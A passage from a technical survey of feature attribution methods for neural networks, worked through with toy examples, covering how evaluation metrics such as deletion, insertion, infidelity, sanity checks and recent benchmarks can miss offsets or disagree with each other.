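3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a longer, more accurate run.
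4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained the difference.

The third step matters for methods that use random samples. In the product example, the Shapley value of x₁ is the average of 6 (when x₁ joins last) and 0 (when it joins first). With ten random orders, x₁ might join last in seven, which gives (4.2, 1.8) instead of (3, 3). Using more orders would remove this apparent disagreement with Integrated Gradients. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.95 with ten orders and 0.095 with a thousand.

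A method is unstable if it gives a different ranking on each run with the same settings. A difference between Integrated Gradients and SHAP is not enough on its own to show that either method is unstable.

A disagreement that reaches the fourth step may still involve no error. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ on min(x₁, x₂) only because they take different paths from the reference to the input. Elsewhere in their survey, Sarpong and Commey list the path among the choices that two methods must share before a disagreement is informative, so it makes sense to check the path in the second step.

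If all of these choices match and the methods still disagree, the next possible cause is a bug in the software. Running both methods on a small model with a known answer can reveal one, as it did for DeepLIFT in Captum.

### Does averaging the maps help?

Averaging maps helps when they estimate the same quantity with independent errors. For example, averaging four runs of a Shapley method, each with 250 random orders, is on average as accurate as one run with 1,000.

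When the methods measure different quantities, their average may not measure any of them. In the product example, the average of the gradient (3, 2), occlusion (6, 6) and Integrated Gradients (3, 3) is about (4, 3.67). The 4 for x₁ is neither the output's rate of change, nor the effect of deleting x₁, nor its share of the total. Rescaling the maps before averaging would change the numbers but not give them a clear meaning.

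Averaging cannot remove an error that all the methods share. For the black cat with a black reference, gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give the dark pixel a score of zero, so their average is also zero. Adding a method with a different weakness can reveal the pixel's influence, but it can also add nonzero scores to irrelevant background. For example, if four methods correctly give a region 0 and uncorrected RISE gives it 0.4, the average is 0.08.

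If two methods are complete and linear and use the same reference, their average is also complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem applies to it too. Averaging Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the same reference therefore cannot provide the guarantee that each one lacks.

In Mahlau and Nolde's ensemble study, described in the previous section, averaging scored best on the insertion test but not on the deletion test. Neither test checks whether the zeros in an averaged map are correct.

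## Do the metrics that rank methods test what matters?

Researchers use metrics such as insertion and deletion to rank attribution methods on networks whose correct maps are unknown. Several of these metrics can give a perfect result to a map with high scores in irrelevant regions.

Suppose a model computes f(x) = 5x₁ + x₂ + 0·x₃, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 6, and the features contribute 5, 1 and 0. One method returns the correct map, (5, 1, 0). Another returns (105, 101, 100), which gives x₃ a score of 100 although the output doesn't depend on it.

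### Metrics that miss an offset

Deletion tests remove features in order of their scores, and insertion tests start with all features removed and restore them. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines two orders for each test and uses the average output as the result.

| Test | Outputs after each step | Average | Better result |
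|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, highest scores first | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | low |
| Deletion, lowest scores first | 6, 5, 0 | 3.67 | high |
| Insertion, highest scores first | 5, 6, 6 | 5.67 | high |
| Insertion, lowest scores first | 0, 1, 6 | 2.33 | low |

Both maps rank the features in the same order, so every number in the table is the same for both. Deleting the lowest-scored features first tests whether the network needs them, but the result is the same whether the map gave them 0 or 100.

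A deletion test can also miss a change in the predicted class, because the original class's logit may stay the same while another class's logit rises above it. Gevaert and colleagues therefore count how many of the highest-scoring pixels they must remove before the predicted class changes. This count also depends only on the order of the scores.

The Pointing Game, a common localisation test, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. Both maps score x₁ highest, so they get the same result here too.

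Sensitivity-n uses the scores themselves, but only to correlate their sums over random sets of n features with the drops in output from removing those sets. Adding a constant c to every score raises every sum by n · c, which leaves the correlation unchanged. For n = 2, removing each of the three possible pairs of features lowers the output by 6, 5 and 1. The first map's sums are 6, 5 and 1, and the second map's are 206, 205 and 201, so both correlations are exactly 1.

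This proof holds only if all the sets are the same size. If the test mixed sets of one and two features, the offset would add 100 to the sums for one-feature sets and 200 to the sums for two-feature sets, and the second map's correlation would fall to 0.46.

### Metrics that use the size of the scores

The energy-based Pointing Game measures the share of a map's total score that falls inside the object's outline. If x₁ and x₂ are the object, the correct map gets 6/6 = 1 and the offset map gets 206/306 = 0.67. However, min-max scaling turns both maps into (1, 0.2, 0), so both get 1 if a researcher rescales them first.

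Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, object that deletion, insertion and remove-and-retrain tests do not measure how noisy a map is. Their metric, RCAP, restores the highest-scoring pixels in steps. At each step it multiplies the class's probability by the restored pixels' share of the total score, and it averages these products. Scores in the background lower this share. But exaggerating the highest scores can also raise RCAP. The map (25, 1, 0) scores higher than the correct map because x₁ has 96% of the total instead of 83%. Huang and Liu also normalise maps to run from 0 to 1. If this normalisation subtracts the minimum, it would hide the offset.

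A test of calibration has to compare the size of the scores with changes in the output. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, does this with a squared error:

INFD = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here φ is the map and I is a random change that the test subtracts from the input. The predicted fall in the output is I · φ, so the map's scores must be per unit of input. In the example every input is 1, so these scores equal the contributions. If the change removes one randomly chosen feature, the correct map has an infidelity of 0. The offset map's prediction is wrong by 100 every time, so its infidelity is 100², or 10,000.

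Because methods use different units, Gevaert and colleagues first multiply each map by the number β that fits the output changes best:

β = E[(I · φ)(f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[(I · φ)²].

The table shows the effect on five maps.

| Map | Infidelity without rescaling | Infidelity with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 2, 0) | 8.67 | 0 |
| (105, 101, 100) | 10,000 | 4.48 |
| (−5, −1, 0) | 34.67 | 0 |
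| (0, 0, 0) | 8.67 | 8.67 |

Rescaling can correct scores that are in the wrong unit, but not scores that are all shifted by a constant. The best multiplier for the offset map is about 0.02, which gives roughly (2.1, 2.0, 2.0), and no multiplier can bring the 100 to zero without also shrinking the other scores. If the fit also allowed an added constant, the offset map's infidelity would be 0.

In the fourth row, every sign is reversed, yet the rescaled map is perfect because the best β is −1. This is a weakness, so researchers who care about signs should require β to be positive.

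### Who chooses the changes?

Infidelity can miss a false background score, depending on how the test changes the input. If the test always removes all three features together, the map (3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of 0 because its scores sum to 6, even though it gives one logit to x₃. Removing one feature at a time raises the map's infidelity to 2. Even then, a low average can hide an error in one region, so checking a particular region requires removing it on its own.

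The choice of input changes also determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that very small changes to single features favour the gradient, removing single features favours occlusion, and removing sets of features with a suitable weighting favours Shapley values. They also computed maps that minimise infidelity directly, which were certain to do well because their scores were fitted to the test. When the changes removed squares from CIFAR-10 images, the map optimised for squares had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for Integrated Gradients.

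Yeh and colleagues tested whether low infidelity helps people. They trained two networks on images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people tried to tell from the maps which half a network used. They were right 88% of the time with the optimised map, compared with 47% to 53% with gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Guessing would give 50%. But the optimised map had an advantage, because the image changes it was optimised for removed one half or the other, which matches the question participants were asked.

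### Unfamiliar images and retraining

Deletion tests that replace scattered pixels with grey produce images unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image looks strange rather than because it has lost evidence for the class. Gevaert and colleagues limit this problem by masking at most 15% of the pixels. Blurred replacements create fewer sharp edges but may leave some of the information in place.

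The choice of replacement matters more for insertion tests than for deletion tests. On ImageNet, when pixels with the highest scores were deleted first, results with a constant replacement had a correlation of 0.87 with those for blurring and 0.85 with those for random values. For insertion, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.54. Insertion may be more sensitive because it starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels.

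Remove-and-retrain removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the data set, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images that contain the replacement pixels, those pixels are no longer unfamiliar when it is tested.

Gevaert and colleagues reject this test for maps of a particular model because the new network can use different evidence, as in the retraining test of RectGrad. Suppose f = x₁ and x₂ is an unused copy of x₁. The correct map is (1, 0), but after x₁ is removed, a new network can learn to use x₂. The wrong map, (0, 1), gets the same result. An ordinary deletion test distinguishes the two maps because only removing x₁ changes the original network's output.

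Retraining doesn't guarantee that the removed area is uninformative, either. If a map highlights the strokes of a handwritten 3, replacing them with a constant leaves a hole in the shape of a 3. Huang and Liu add that the result depends on how the researchers train the new network. Remove-and-retrain is therefore better suited to finding which pixels in the data carry information about the class.

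### What a sanity check can establish

A sanity check randomises some of the network's weights and compares a method's maps before and after. Whether the method passes can depend on how the researchers compare the maps. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50 and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of maps. The last row is their map optimised for removed squares.

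| Method | Correlation, signed scores | Correlation, absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Optimised for squares | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The signed maps changed almost completely, but the absolute maps kept much of their structure. This can happen when scores change sign but keep their magnitude. For example, if (3, −2, 1) becomes (−3, 2, −1), the rank correlation is −1 for the signed scores and 1 for the absolute scores.

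A high correlation between absolute maps is not necessarily a fault. Randomising the last layer leaves the earlier layers trained, and they still determine which parts of the image the network can respond to. If the first layer ignores a pixel, that pixel's gradient stays at zero whatever happens to the later layers. This zero would survive randomisation from the output backwards until the first layer was reached, but would probably disappear at once if randomisation started at the input. A similarity score therefore has little meaning unless researchers report which layers they randomised.

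Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a method that drew new random scores every time would pass, and so would one that added 100 to every score of a good map.

### Comparing deletion scores across networks

Comparing networks by their deletion scores can be misleading. AOPC, a common version of the deletion test, averages the drop in output over the steps. In the example, the best order gives drops of 5, 6 and 6, for an AOPC of 5.67. The worst order gives 2.33. For a second model, 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the best and worst orders give 4.67 and 3.33.

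Suppose a map for the first model ranks the irrelevant x₃ ahead of x₂. Its AOPC is (5 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5.33, higher than a perfect map gets for the second model. Rescaling each AOPC between the lowest and highest values possible for its model corrects this. The flawed map then gets (5.33 − 2.33)/(5.67 − 2.33) = 0.9, and the perfect map for the second model gets 1.

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) found that AOPC's limits differ clearly between language models on short film and business reviews. Normalising changed the ranking of the models substantially but largely preserved the ranking of the attribution methods. The correction is therefore more important for comparing the faithfulness of maps between networks than for comparing methods on one network. Normalised AOPC is still insensitive to an offset in the attribution scores, because it depends only on their order.

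### Do the metrics agree with each other?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett et al., 2019) uses two reliability tests from psychology. The first treats each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and measures the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often consider ratings unreliable when α is below 0.65.

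The second test measures whether different methods score well on the same images. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 for deletion with the highest scores first, but only from 0.13 to 0.18 for a metric called Faithfulness. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes reliability as necessary for a test to be valid, that is, to measure what it should. But reliability is not sufficient, since a metric could consistently reward the wrong property.

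Gevaert and colleagues extended this work to 14 methods and eight image data sets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Most pairs of metrics had low correlations, and most metrics ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. The rankings also depended on the data set. By most metrics, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs. But DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on most images of handwritten digits by almost every metric.

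The most consistent metric measured how well the highest-scoring pixels covered an adversarial patch, a pattern pasted into the image to change the prediction. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did best. Both produce coarse maps, which may help them cover a compact patch.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) presented LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers photographs, medical images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds, with 7,560 combinations. For each method, they tested whether the metrics' rankings varied significantly less than random rankings would. The metrics agreed by this test in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, but in only about 27% for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM. At the significance level they used, random rankings would pass the test about 10% of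 the time.

LATEC uses many metrics, ranks the methods on each one, and reports both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. This reduces the influence of any single metric and shows how much the metrics disagree. But if most of the metrics don't test a property, averaging them can't make up for that. Expected Gradients, for example, ranked best in LATEC despite the high background scores that Yang and colleagues reported for it.

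Klein and colleagues also found a problem with the three complexity metrics, which are meant to reward concise maps. The metrics treat each pixel separately, so they score a few scattered pixels as simpler than one compact region. They therefore ranked Grad-CAM and similar methods as complex, although those methods' maps look less noisy.

### The benchmark of August 2026

Nishankar and colleagues asked whether rankings from convolutional networks carry over to vision transformers. They applied 13 methods to eight trained networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is convolutional, MobileViT mixes convolutions with attention, and the other six are transformers. Two methods that need attention weights ran only on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer.

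The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies when noise is added to the image. "Box" is the ordinary Pointing Game, and "outline" is the energy-based version that uses the object's exact shape.

| Network | Grad-CAM, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
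| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Chance | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On the box test, Grad-CAM was first or tied for first on five networks but last of 11 methods on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.97 on ResNet-50 but 0.49 on ViT-B/16, which is below chance. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the methods. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17.

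The EfficientViT networks use a form of attention that needs less compute and lets every position draw on the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues found that this made the last layer's activations more uniform, which may explain why Grad-CAM's peak missed the object. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture alone may not explain the changes.

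The box test has a high chance level because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92, which made them hard to tell apart. In the outline test, which avoids this ceiling, VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. None of the six methods in this test put more than 60% of its total score on the object.

That last figure probably understates how well the methods do, because the researchers scored absolute values, which inflate noisy backgrounds, and a network may use the background. They also applied min-max scaling, so even the outline test could not detect a constant offset.

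Their main test of faithfulness was a correlation like sensitivity-n. For each image, they removed 20 random sets of 224 features, each less than half a per cent of the image. The average correlations ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, and a test for consistent differences between methods across the networks found none (p = 0.57). The correlations for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. With 20 points and no relationship, the standard deviation would be about 1/√19 = 0.23, so the result for a single image was almost pure noise.

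Nishankar and colleagues limit this conclusion to their settings, which used 20 sets instead of the software's usual 100. Taking the absolute values of the maps may also have contributed. Suppose removing each of three features changes the output by 3, −2 and 0. The signed map (3, −2, 0) has a correlation of 1 with these changes, while the absolute map (3, 2, 0) has a correlation of 0.43.

The result for a second faithfulness metric, which removed 448 features at a time, was inconclusive (p = 0.055 after correction for testing five metrics). Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on this metric with ResNet-50 but −0.093 with MaxViT-S.

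Localisation, stability and sparseness separated the methods only coarsely. With eight networks, two methods' average ranks, out of 11, had to differ by more than 5.34 to count as significantly different. SmoothGrad had the best average rank on the box test but was significantly better than only the plain gradient and gradient times input.

Stability, measured as the largest change in the map after slight changes to the image, is weak evidence of correctness. Yeh and colleagues pointed out that a map that never changes is perfectly stable. Attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its box score of 0.64 was close to chance.

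Sparseness measures how concentrated the scores are, so adding the same offset to every score changes it. On the Gini coefficient, a common measure of sparseness, (5, 1, 0) scores 0.56 and (105, 101, 100) scores 0.01. RISE scored only 0.02 to 0.04 on the benchmark's similar measure. RISE's known offset could explain this, although min-max scaling should have removed it. A sparse map can still be wrong, since (0, 1, 5) is exactly as sparse as the correct map, (5, 1, 0).

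### Choosing a metric for a purpose

Some metrics disagree because they measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that pairs of metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the selected features are removed, so a large fall is good, whereas sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those features remain, so a small fall is good.

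The function f(x) = 2x₁x₂ + x₃ outputs 3 at (1, 1, 1). Removing x₁ lowers the output by 2 and removing x₃ lowers it by 1, so comprehensiveness ranks x₁ above x₃. Keeping only x₁ gives an output of 0 and keeping only x₃ gives 1, so sufficiency ranks x₃ above x₁. Deletion and insertion can give different rankings for the same reason.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, so that has to be chosen to suit the intended use. Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send after refusing credit, which states the principal reasons. Suppose a model refuses anyone with high debt or missed payments, and an applicant has both. A notice that names only the debt scores perfectly on sufficiency, because the debt alone is enough for a refusal. But under the official interpretation of the rules, the lender can't leave out a principal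 reason, and the applicant would still be refused after paying off the debt. A notice that names both factors scores higher on comprehensiveness, because the model approves the applicant only when both are removed.
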